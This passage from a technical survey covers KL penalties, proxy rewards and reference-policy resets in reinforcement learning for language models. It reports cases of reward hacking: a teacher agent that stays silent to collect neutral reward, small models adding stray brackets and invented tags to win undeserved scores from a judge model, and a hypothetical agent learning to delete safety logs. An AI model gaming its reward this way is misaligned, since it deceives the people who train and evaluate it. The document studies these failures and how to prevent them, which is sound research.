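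The agent learned to use most of its budget in the first few turns and then stay silent, which used very little more. This worked because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and Mixtral predicts more silence once both sides have been silent for a few turns. With a budget of 20, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the untrained teacher above the agent 85% of the time when the agent had a budget of 10, and 89% when it had a budget of 20.

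A divergence budget of 10 lets an agent regularly produce conversations that have a probability of about $e^{-10}$, or 1 in 22,000, under the reference. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly ignore a student, so the agent is probably further from human behaviour than the measured divergence suggests. In longer conversations with the same total budget, divergence per token was lower, but the agent was silent at least as often. The researchers advise engineers to monitor the total divergence.

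The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple, but not because it maximizes reward, so the result doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing behaviour has a short description. Cohen and colleagues also discarded one of the four runs with a budget of 10 because the agent had learned too little. The idealized imitator is far from any real model, though they argue that a flaw in ideal reasoning should worry people whose models are getting closer to that ideal.

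To fix this, they propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible rule gives it. If three rules put the chance of deleting the logs at 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the imitator uses 0, and an agent whose divergence from the imitator is finite can never delete them. As long as the true rule is among the plausible ones, the agent's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the person. The imitator's probabilities no longer add up to 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks for help. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and it would also prevent useful behaviour that no human would think of.

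### Small changes in actions and large changes in states

As the silent teacher example shows, outcomes can change a lot even when the average divergence is low. Many small changes can have the same effect. Suppose a cleaning robot works beside a staircase for up to 100 steps, and a fall ends the run. At each step, the reference policy falls with probability 0.001 and the trained agent with probability 0.01. The KL divergence is only about 0.014 per step, but the reference falls in 10% of runs and the agent in 63%.

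The divergence adds up to about 0.9 over the run, which is a better warning but still a poor measure of harm. Suppose the robot has two brushes and the reference policy uses each half the time. A robot that always uses the better brush, and is otherwise unchanged, has a divergence of 0.69 per step, or about 66 over a run. A penalty on actions is therefore more than 70 times as large for the better brush as for the extra falls, and no choice of $\beta$ changes that ratio. A penalty on the places the robot visits would increase with the extra falls but would not depend on which brush it uses.

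Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compared these two kinds of penalty. Designers usually optimize a proxy, a reward that only approximates what they want. A designer of self-driving cars might reward average speed because, when humans drive in ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. That correlation can break down once an agent optimizes speed. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking if the agent ends up with less true reward than the reference policy.

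They prove that a penalty on visited states and actions can prevent this. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The chi-squared divergence from the reference is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\left(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

Rescale the proxy $P$ and the true reward $R$ so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and let $r$ be their correlation there. Then $P = rR + e$, where the error $e$ has variance $1-r^2$ under the reference. The agent can raise $P$ by raising $e$ alone, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far the average of $e$ can rise, which gives

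$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \geq \frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\right).$$

Suppose $r = 0.8$ and the agent has raised the proxy by 2 standard deviations. If $\chi^2 = 4$, the true reward has risen by at least 1 standard deviation. If $\chi^2 = 16$, the bound is negative, so the true reward may have fallen. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the penalty strength in the original units as $\beta = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation. Few theories give a specific $\beta$ as this one does, but a designer who can't measure the true reward has to guess $r$.

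Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and a language model trained from human feedback. To estimate how far the visited states had moved, they trained a second network to tell the two policies' experiences apart. Penalties on visited states gave more true reward in all four settings. In some settings, the researchers struggled to find an action-penalty strength that prevented reward hacking and still allowed real improvement. The chi-squared version was less sensitive to $\beta$ than a KL version and often gave more reward.

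### Rare texts with enormous rewards

The bound assumes that the proxy has a finite standard deviation under the reference policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study rewards that break even milder assumptions. They write the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the reward model's error, and ask how often the reference policy produces extreme values.

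A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy almost always produces the same texts as the reference, but occasionally produces one with an enormous proxy reward.

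For example, suppose the reference exceeds a reward of $t$ with probability $t^{-2}$, and the agent raises that probability to $10/t$. Rewards above $t$ average $2t$, so the average reward rises by about 20 no matter how large $t$ is. The table compares this with a light-tailed reward, which exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | How often the agent exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
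|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the agent can keep the gain and shrink the divergence by choosing rarer and more extreme texts, while with the light tail the divergence stays near 10. If the extreme rewards come from the error and true quality is light-tailed, true quality ends up no better than the reference's as the divergence goes to zero, however high the reward.

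KL divergence still has this weakness when it compares visited states instead of actions. Chi-squared divergence does better in this example, staying at about 100 in both rows, but it would also shrink towards zero with a tail of $t^{-1.5}$, which still has a finite mean.

The proof applies to language models because adding a token to a text has a predictable result and the reward depends only on the finished text. It doesn't assume that error and quality are independent. The reassuring result, that weakening the penalty makes true quality as high as you like, assumes that error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and that quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues think independence probably fails in practice.

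The theorem shows that bad policies with low divergence exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely grow together under an ordinary penalty. They think the failure is more likely if engineers cap the divergence or adjust $\beta$ to hold it at a target, because the agent can then raise its reward by making the rare texts more extreme. A reward with an upper limit prevents the catastrophic case.

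They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The rewards for 16,000 texts from a chat model looked light-tailed, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. A search for high-reward texts found one that scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3. An agent that used it 1% of the time would raise its average reward by about 0.02 at a divergence of about 13, which is a very small gain for that much divergence. So the failure didn't appear in these models, but a sample of a few thousand texts can miss rare extremes.

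### Correct solutions that training loses

A language model can also get worse by losing correct solutions it already had, even if the reward is exactly right. Engineers often train models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Suppose the reference model solves a problem in eleven correct ways, one with probability 0.9 and the other ten with probability 0.01 each, and training then reduces the probability of each of the ten to one in a million. The model has in effect lost ten of its eleven solutions, but its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.105.

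The usual penalty is small here because it averages over the texts the trained model writes, and the model now writes only a text that is also likely under the reference. Reversing the formula gives the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the reference's texts and so counts the ones the trained model no longer writes. In this example it is 0.83, about eight times the usual penalty.

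The exact optimum of the penalized objective only reweights the reference by reward, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) also derives, so solutions that earn the same reward should keep their original proportions. Training that drops the ten solutions has therefore missed the optimum, and the incentive to restore them is tiny. With $\beta = 0.001$, the strength used for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, dropping them lowers the model's score by about 0.0001 points, while a correct answer earns 1 point.

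Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, explain why the lost solutions don't come back. The model keeps a score $z_k$ for each possible next token $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities. If it samples some other token, the score of $k$ changes by

$$\Delta z_k = -\eta A\,\pi(k),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ is positive if the sampled answer did better than average and negative if it did worse. A correct answer therefore lowers the scores of tokens that would have begun other correct answers. A wrong answer raises the scores of the alternatives, but in proportion to their present probability. A token at 0.9 gets 90,000 times the boost of a token at 0.00001.

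Sampling makes the loss harder to reverse. If the model writes 16 answers per problem, a solution with probability 0.01 appears in about 15% of these sets of 16, but one with probability 0.000001 appears in about 1 in 60,000. The program can't reward a solution that never appears, and if it estimates the KL penalty from the same answers, the missing solution doesn't contribute to that estimate either.

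Wang and colleagues measured the effects on five sets of mathematics problems. In the table, accuracy is the average percentage of correct answers, and coverage is the percentage of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 or 256 attempts. GRPO is a common training algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | Anchored Policy Optimization |
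|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | 22.4 | 42.7 | 37.8 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Coverage | 71.9 | 70.6 | 72.9 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Accuracy | 27.7 | 48.7 | 44.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Coverage | 77.0 | 76.6 | 75.1 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Accuracy | 18.8 | 25.1 | 22.0 | 25.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Coverage | 55.1 | 43.8 | 47.0 | 47.1 |

The KL penalty lowered accuracy on all three models and didn't reliably protect coverage. But only the Llama model lost much coverage, and it still solved most of the problems it could solve before. Coverage counts problems, not solutions, so a model could lose ten ways of solving a problem without changing its score. The example of the eleven solutions shows that the penalty permits losses on that scale, but these results don't show that they are common.

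Anchored Policy Optimization changes only how training responds to wrong answers. It lowers the probability of the token the model produced and raises the combined probability of the other tokens among the reference model's eight most likely. The model can still become very confident in a correct answer without any penalty. Wang and colleagues chose eight because, in worked solutions to 1,000 problems, the next token was the reference's most likely token 84% of the time and among its top eight 97% of the time. Applying an ordinary KL penalty only to wrong answers worked less well, with 46.8% accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so restricting the penalty to wrong answers doesn't explain the whole gain. The differences in coverage are small. Two of the five test sets have only 30 problems each, and solving one more problem in either raises the average by 0.7 points.

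In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied late training by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its score on a separate set of competition problems peaked, making that version the reference, and continuing with different penalty strengths ($\beta$). With $\beta$ at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the score eventually fell, although the reward on the training problems had kept rising in the original run. With $\beta = 1$, the score stayed stable but stopped improving. Larger penalties greatly reduced the ordinary KL divergence, while the forward divergence fell much more slowly.

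Huang and colleagues conclude that the model was dropping good ways of reasoning. The measurements are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, because the forward divergence also rises when a model drops the reference's wrong answers, as training is meant to make it do.

Their method, ARMOR, addresses the sampling problem by adding one correct answer from the reference model to each group of answers during training. In the example, the added answer would be one of the ten rare solutions about a tenth of the time, even if the trained model had stopped producing them. ARMOR also drops the KL penalty and calculates updates for a mixture of the trained and reference policies, which allows larger changes to tokens that are likely under the reference policy.

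Starting from the best earlier version, ARMOR raised average accuracy on three sets of competition problems from 40.6% to 45.8%, and from 45.6% to 54.3% on a second model. These runs also replaced the reference with newer copies. Huang and colleagues used one of the three sets to pick the best version of each model, which favours its results, but scores also rose on the other two. Adding reference answers without the mixture kept training stable at a lower level, while the mixture alone raised the peak but didn't prevent the later decline.

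ARMOR takes about 25% more computing time to generate answers, because the reference model makes four attempts at every problem. If all four fail, the program leaves the problem out of that round of training. A problem that the reference solves in 10% of attempts is kept only about a third of the time, even if the trained model has since become much better at it.

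## Refreshing or removing an outdated reference policy, 2023–2026

A reference policy becomes outdated as training improves the model. Once the trained model can solve problems that the original can't, penalizing it for differing from the original also penalizes it for solving those problems.

The earlier rare action, which has probability 0.001 under the reference policy and earns 1 point more than the alternatives, shows how this can stop learning. Training favours an action as long as its reward, minus $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is above average. At the start the two policies are identical, so the action has its full advantage of 1 point. With $\beta = 0.5$, the penalty cancels half of that advantage once the odds of taking the action have grown 2.7-fold, and all of it at 7.4-fold. The policy then stops changing, with the action's probability at only 0.007.

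*Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a long training run, describes the same effect in a language model. As training goes on, the KL term can come to dominate the loss (the quantity that training reduces), and policy updates shrink.

### Early repairs, 2023–2024

Elastic Reset, a method from 2023, periodically moves the policy back towards earlier versions of itself instead of changing the reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes how Elastic Reset keeps a running average of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. After a fixed number of steps, the method replaces the model with this average and restarts the average from the original model.

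TR-DPO (2024) modifies DPO, a method that trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. DPO normally compares the model with its original version throughout training, whereas TR-DPO periodically makes the current model the new reference. This was meant to fix a fault in DPO, which often lowers the probability of the better answer along with that of the worse one. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this fault doesn't occur in methods that learn from the model's own fresh answers, so it can't explain why resetting the reference helps those methods.

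Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) also argued in *SelfBC* that a fixed reference holds agents back in offline reinforcement learning. They started from a method that penalizes the squared difference between the agent's action and the recorded one. As they lowered the penalty weight $\beta$, the agent moved further from the recorded behaviour. Its score rose at first, because a strong penalty had kept it close to mediocre data, then fell because the weaker penalty made training unstable.

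SelfBC instead penalizes distance from a moving average of the agent's own earlier policies. The average starts from a policy trained with the ordinary penalty, and each update moves it a tiny fraction of the way towards the current policy. Liu and colleagues prove that the reference improves almost steadily. They report the best results among methods that constrain the policy on simulated walking and running tasks, particularly when the data didn't come from experts. They argue that each update takes the reference only slightly further from the data. But slight changes can add up, and an offline agent can't check its estimate of an unfamiliar action by trying it.

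### Dropping the penalty

In 2025, engineers training models to reason disagreed about whether to keep the KL penalty. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, removed it. According to *Scaling Up RL*, DAPO's designers and several other groups argued that a model naturally moves far from its starting point as it learns to write long chains of reasoning.

DAPO still uses a reference, but a very recent one. Like GRPO, it compares each token's probability with its value when the model wrote the current batch of answers. If the limit is 0.2, the objective gives no incentive to raise the probability more than 20% above that value before the next batch. A token with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one with probability 0.001 can gain only 0.0002. DAPO lets engineers raise the upper limit without changing the lower one, so the probabilities of rare tokens can increase more. It also skips problems that the model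 always or never solves, because equally good answers give no training signal when compared.

Whether an engineer can safely drop the penalty depends on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics with two kinds of reward, an exact check of the answer and a score from a language model acting as a judge. Both included points for correct formatting. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. The last column is for gradient regularization, which uses no reference policy. This method penalizes the squared size of the training gradient, which steers the model away from parameter settings where a small change would greatly change the reward.

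| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Exact check, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the exact check, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and made little difference to the larger one's. With the judge, the larger model trained without a penalty ended up far worse than it began. In the judge experiments, the smaller model added stray brackets and invented tags, which caused the judge to give undeserved high scores. The researchers didn't tune $\beta$ for these tests, so a better value might have reduced the accuracy lost to the penalty.

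Large developers differ on whether to keep the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the models trained without it and Kimi K2 among those trained with it. NVIDIA's researchers think the argument for removing it applies mainly to models that haven't already been trained on worked examples. Their own starting model could already write coherent reasoning, and they found that a small penalty kept training stable and preserved variety in the answers.

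### Replacing the reference at intervals

NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) keeps the penalty but resets the reference. The researchers started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. They trained it on about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with $\beta = 0.0001$.

They monitored the model on a separate set of validation problems. When its scores fell sharply or stopped improving, they did what they call a hard reset, which replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained policy. The reset also clears the optimizer's running averages of past gradients, which affect the size of the next updates.

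Training took eight consecutive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours. Near the end of the first run, training became unstable and validation scores fell. After a hard reset, the researchers continued with the same settings, and the scores improved again. This is the clearest evidence for resets in the report, though clearing the optimizer's memory may have caused some of the recovery. In later runs, the researchers also added new tasks, penalized answers that didn't end properly, doubled the number of answers per problem and finally allowed longer answers.

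The reported average gains over the starting model are 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming, 25.1% on science, 18.1% on following instructions and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains come from the whole procedure, including DAPO's changes to GRPO and the large set of tasks, so they don't measure the effect of resetting the reference alone.

### A reference that follows the policy

A moving average avoids having to decide when to reset. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, update the reference's parameters after every training step:

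$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-m)\,\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the current policy's parameters, and $m$ is between 0 and 1. If $m$ is close to 1, the reference follows the current policy slowly.

Their equations also show why a fixed reference stops progress and a moving one doesn't. Let $\delta$ be how far the reference lags behind the policy in one direction. Suppose the reward pushes the policy forward by $u$ at each step, and the penalty pulls it back by $c\,\delta$, where $c$ increases with $\beta$ and the learning rate. The lag then changes according to

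$$\delta_{t+1} = (m - c)\,\delta_t + u.$$

If $u$ and $c$ change slowly, the lag settles at $u/(1-m+c)$. Subtracting the penalty's pull from the reward's push leaves a speed of

$$u \cdot \frac{1-m}{1-m+c}.$$

With $m = 0.99$ and $c = 0.01$, the policy keeps moving at half the speed it would have without a penalty. With a fixed reference ($m = 1$), the speed falls to zero.

This works only if the penalty's pull isn't too strong for the learning rate. If $c$ is between $m$ and $1+m$, the policy overshoots the reference, and the lag changes sign at each step while it settles. If $c$ is above $1+m$, each overshoot is larger than the last.

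Zhang and Ba combined the moving reference with a more accurate calculation of the KL divergence. GRPO's usual estimate uses only the token the model wrote. Their version compares the two policies' probabilities exactly for the most likely tokens and estimates the rest from a sample. This also changes the penalty's gradient. GRPO's estimate is correct on average, but its gradient is that of the forward divergence, which averages over the reference's answers.

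With both changes, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 53.9% of a set of olympiad problems, compared with 50.8% for GRPO. The gains were larger for a 3-billion-parameter model that answered questions using a search engine. Its score rose from 29.7% to 45.8% on one set of questions and from 12.8% to 34.7% on another. These scores reflect both changes, so they don't show how much the moving reference contributed.

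### How training can lose the best answer

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to move the reference. The theory concerns coverage, measured as the average number of answers a model has to write to produce one with the highest possible reward. A model that gives the best answer a tenth of the time needs 10 attempts on average. Coverage matters during training because, when rewards are only 0 or 1, the model learns nothing from a batch with no correct answer.

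Training can make coverage worse even while the average reward rises. Suppose a model gives the best answer, worth 1 point, with probability 0.1. It gives a good answer, worth 0.9, with probability 0.5. A huge number of useless answers, worth nothing, share the remaining 0.4. The average reward $J$ is 0.55. In basic policy-gradient training, known as REINFORCE, each answer has a score that determines its probability relative to the others. One step changes the score of answer $y$ by

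$$\alpha\,\pi(y)\,(r(y) - J),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. This is $0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.045$ times $\alpha$ for the best answer, but $0.5 \times 0.35 = 0.175$ times $\alpha$ for the good one. The good answer gains almost four times as much because it is more common.

Probabilities must add up to 1, so the best answer can become rarer even though its score has risen. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the first step lowers its probability from 0.1 to 0.099 and raises the average reward from 0.55 to 0.557. If training continues in small steps until the useless answers have a combined probability of 1%, the best answer's probability falls to about 0.004. The model would then need roughly 260 attempts to produce it instead of 10, although the average reward is 0.89. Recovery is slow because the size of each step is also proportional to the answer's probability, which is now tiny.

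Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse and prove that it can be extreme. For any small target gap $\varepsilon$, they construct a problem in which the original model gives the best answer at least one time in six, yet REINFORCE needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ before its reward is reliably within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. During training, the average reward never falls, but the number of attempts needed to find the best answer also grows exponentially. Sampling from the original model and keeping the best answer would take only a handful of attempts.

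The result assumes exact gradients, so unlucky sampling isn't the cause. It also holds with or without a KL penalty towards the original model, so removing the penalty doesn't solve the problem.

The penalty fails because it has to be weak. A much stronger one would keep the best answer from becoming rare, but would also keep it from becoming common. In the example above, the optimal policy gives the best answer 97% of the time if $\beta = 0.02$, but only about a third of the time if $\beta = 0.1$. With $\beta = 0.02$, once the best answer's probability has fallen to 0.004, the penalty adds only about 0.065 points to its reward, and training multiplies that bonus by the answer's probability.

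The theorem shows that such problems exist but doesn't establish how often they arise. Huang and colleagues expect the same failure in practice because their example is so simple, but they don't measure it in a language model.

### What repeated resets guarantee

Resets let a model move far from the original over many rounds, even with a strong penalty in each round. An exactly solved round multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Answers with the same reward therefore change by the same factor, however common they are. With $\beta = 1$, the first round in the example raises the best answer from 0.1 to 0.143 and the good one from 0.5 to 0.647. The best answer's probability also rises in every later round.

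Real training only approximates this. Huang and colleagues prove that the method still works if the policy at the end of each round is close enough to that round's exact solution. Let $C$ be the average number of attempts the original model needs and $T$ the number of rounds. Each round's KL divergence from its exact solution must be at most

$$\frac{1}{64\,C\,T^2\log(eT)}.$$

The final reward is then within $\beta\log(2C)/T$ of the maximum. For most prompts, every policy along the way also gives the best answers at least half as often as the original model did.

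With $C = 10$, $T = 50$ and $\beta = 1$, the final shortfall is at most 0.06. But the permitted error in each round is about 0.0000001, and "most prompts" means at least 77% of them. Huang and colleagues note that engineers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round. Their theory suggests solving each round's problem fairly well before moving the reference again.

They also prove that particular algorithms can meet the requirement. One is a simplified PPO, the algorithm GRPO is based on, with the KL penalty and resets but no clipping. The number of steps it needs grows roughly with $1/\varepsilon^3$, instead of exponentially. The bounds leave out constant factors, so they show how the number of steps grows, but not which method will finish first in a particular run. In a small simulation using exact gradients, the algorithm with a reset every 100 steps improved steadily, while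 REINFORCE spent a long time on a plateau.

These complete guarantees apply to a much simpler learner than a language model. Training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features, and the reward must be a weighted sum of the same features. The theory treats a whole answer as one choice and doesn't cover tasks with many rounds of interaction. For a version of PPO with clipping and a more general policy, Huang and colleagues bound the number of samples needed but assume that the optimization in each training round succeeds.

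Some large models are already trained with a similar procedure. Huang and colleagues identify resets in the published training methods for Kimi K1.5 and K2. These methods fit the policy's log-probability ratios to rewards instead of using an explicit KL penalty.

### Many strong penalties and one weak one

Resets remove the limit that the original reference placed on the policy. Let $\pi_0$ be the original policy, and suppose training solves every round exactly. After the first round,

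$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}.$$

The second round starts from $\pi_1$ and multiplies by the same factor again, so $\pi_2 \propto \pi_0\,e^{2r/\beta}$. After $k$ rounds,

$$\pi_k \propto \pi_0\,e^{kr/\beta}.$$

This is also the optimum for a single penalty of strength $\beta/k$ towards the original policy. For example, 50 rounds with $\beta = 1$ lead to the same policy as one round with $\beta = 0.02$.

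The table applies this to the rare action with $\beta = 0.5$. The KL divergences compare the policy at the end of each round with that round's reference and with the original policy.

| Rounds completed | Probability of the rare action | KL from that round's reference | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.288 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
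| 4 | 0.749 | 0.45 | 4.61 |
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.16 | 6.43 |

Five rounds raise the probability from 0.001 to about 0.957, as would a single round with a penalty coefficient of 0.1. With resets, the penalty is at most 0.23 points in each round, whereas the final policy would lose 3.2 points if measured against the original reference.

The number of resets therefore matters as much as $\beta$. Repeatedly resetting the reference while keeping $\beta$ at 0.5 gradually removes the effect of the penalty. After enough rounds, the policy will choose the action with the highest reward almost every time, as it would without a penalty. This is an improvement if the reward is right. But if the rare action is deleting the safety logs and the reward model mistakenly favours it, the same five rounds will lead an agent that almost never deleted the logs to do so nearly always.

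Even repeated resets can't raise a probability of zero, and they don't shorten the first wait for a rare action, which is about 1,000 attempts. The wait falls only once the action is more common, to about 136 attempts at the start of the second round and 19 at the start of the third.

### Resets compared with a weakening penalty

If $k$ resets and a penalty of $\beta/k$ have the same optimum, keeping the reference fixed and using the weaker penalty could be a simpler alternative to resetting. Ackermann and colleagues tested this alternative by training models to summarize Reddit posts, with a large reward model standing in for human judgement. They used the large model's preferences to train a smaller reward model, which provided the rewards for training the summarization models, and then used the larger one to judge the results. This let them check whether a higher training reward meant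 better summaries.

The next table shows how often the larger reward model scored each model's summary higher than the human-written one. GRPO with resets replaced the reference policy at regular intervals, usually every 200 gradient steps.

| Model | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
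| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With GRPO, resets improved three of the four models by 8 to 16 points and made almost no difference to the fourth. They had little effect on DPO.

For the smaller Pythia model, Ackermann and colleagues compared resets at $\beta = 0.3$ with a fixed reference at $\beta = 0.06$. After five rounds of resets, the two should have the same optimum. After 1,200 steps, the two models earned similar rewards from the smaller reward model, as the formula predicts, but the model with resets scored much higher on the larger reward model. None of the other fixed values of $\beta$ they tried matched the resets either.

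They also tried a schedule that kept the original reference but lowered the penalty to $\beta/i$ in round $i$. If training solved every round exactly, this agent would have the same target in each round as the one with resets. The schedule did better than a constant penalty but worse than resets.

The similar training rewards suggest that faster learning wasn't the reason, so coverage collapse probably doesn't explain this result. Ackermann and colleagues attribute it to the region where the policy ends each round. Right after a reset, the gradient is large and the reward rises quickly. The reward then levels off. If training continues, the gradient shrinks, the policy becomes less sensitive to small random changes in its parameters, and the smaller reward model becomes more accurate on the answers the policy now writes. The next round's penalty keeps the policy near this more reliable region,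 which a weaker penalty towards the original model doesn't do.

This explanation suggests continuing each round after the reward stops rising, and longer rounds did generally work better. Ackermann and colleagues chose 200 steps because 400 took too much compute. Their measurements support a link between small gradients and accurate rewards, but the mathematical argument assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, whereas language-model answers are discrete. The policy could also settle in a region where the reward model is wrong but insensitive to small changes. They acknowledge this risk, though they didn't see it happen.

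The advantage of resets mostly disappeared on a second task, general instruction following. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano, the language model used as a judge, rated the trained model's answer above a reference answer.

| Model size | No penalty | Fixed reference | Resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
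| 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

The researchers repeated the whole procedure twice more for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with new starting models and new reward models. Resets scored 22.3% against 25.1% for the fixed reference in one repeat, and 42.4% against 38.5% in the other. They did better than the fixed reference only with the most accurate of the three reward models. Three runs are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what we would expect from the formula for $k$ rounds, since each reset gives the policy more freedom to follow the reward model, including its mistakes.

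### Drift from the original model

After a reset, the measured KL divergence returns to zero, however far the policy has moved in total. In the table for the rare action, the divergence from the latest reference peaks at about 0.45, while the divergence from the original reaches 6.43. An engineer who monitors only divergence from the latest reference would see a series of small changes. The stepwise inaction baseline had a similar weakness in the red-light example, where the harm the agent had set in motion became part of the reference.

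The choice of copy also matters, because if the policy has already got worse when the engineer resets the reference, the penalty will hold it near the worse version. ARMOR avoided this by using the version with the best validation score as its reference. ProRL used validation scores to decide when to reset the reference.

Training rewards are a poor basis for deciding when to refresh or remove a reference policy. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs that failed on one or a few GPUs, mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Resetting the reference near the end of such a run would have made the less accurate policy the new reference. Small validation sets can also mislead. Verma mentions an evaluation whose rankings changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500. If a model solves half the problems, the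 standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 problems and about 2 with 500, so an apparent plateau or decline on a small set may be noise.

Keeping the original model lets an engineer detect drift by measuring the current model's total divergence from it and comparing the two on tasks that the reward doesn't cover. The original model can also remain part of the penalty. Liu and colleagues mention CPI-RE, an offline method that updates its reference policy but keeps a constraint based on the recorded data.

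A short calculation shows what two references would do in the rare-action example. Suppose the agent loses $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the latest reference and $\beta_0$ times its divergence from the original policy. Let $L_k$ be the logarithm of the factor by which the rare action's odds have grown after $k$ rounds. If each round is solved exactly,

$$L_{k+1} = \frac{\beta L_k + 1}{\beta + \beta_0}.$$

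$L_k$ approaches $1/\beta_0$ but never exceeds it, however many resets follow. The penalty towards the latest reference affects only how quickly $L_k$ approaches this limit. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\beta_0 = 0.2$, the probability of the rare action levels off at 0.129, whereas with resets alone it reached 0.957 in five rounds. The limit reduces the damage from a wrong reward, but it also means that the agent takes the better action only about one time in eight when the reward is right.
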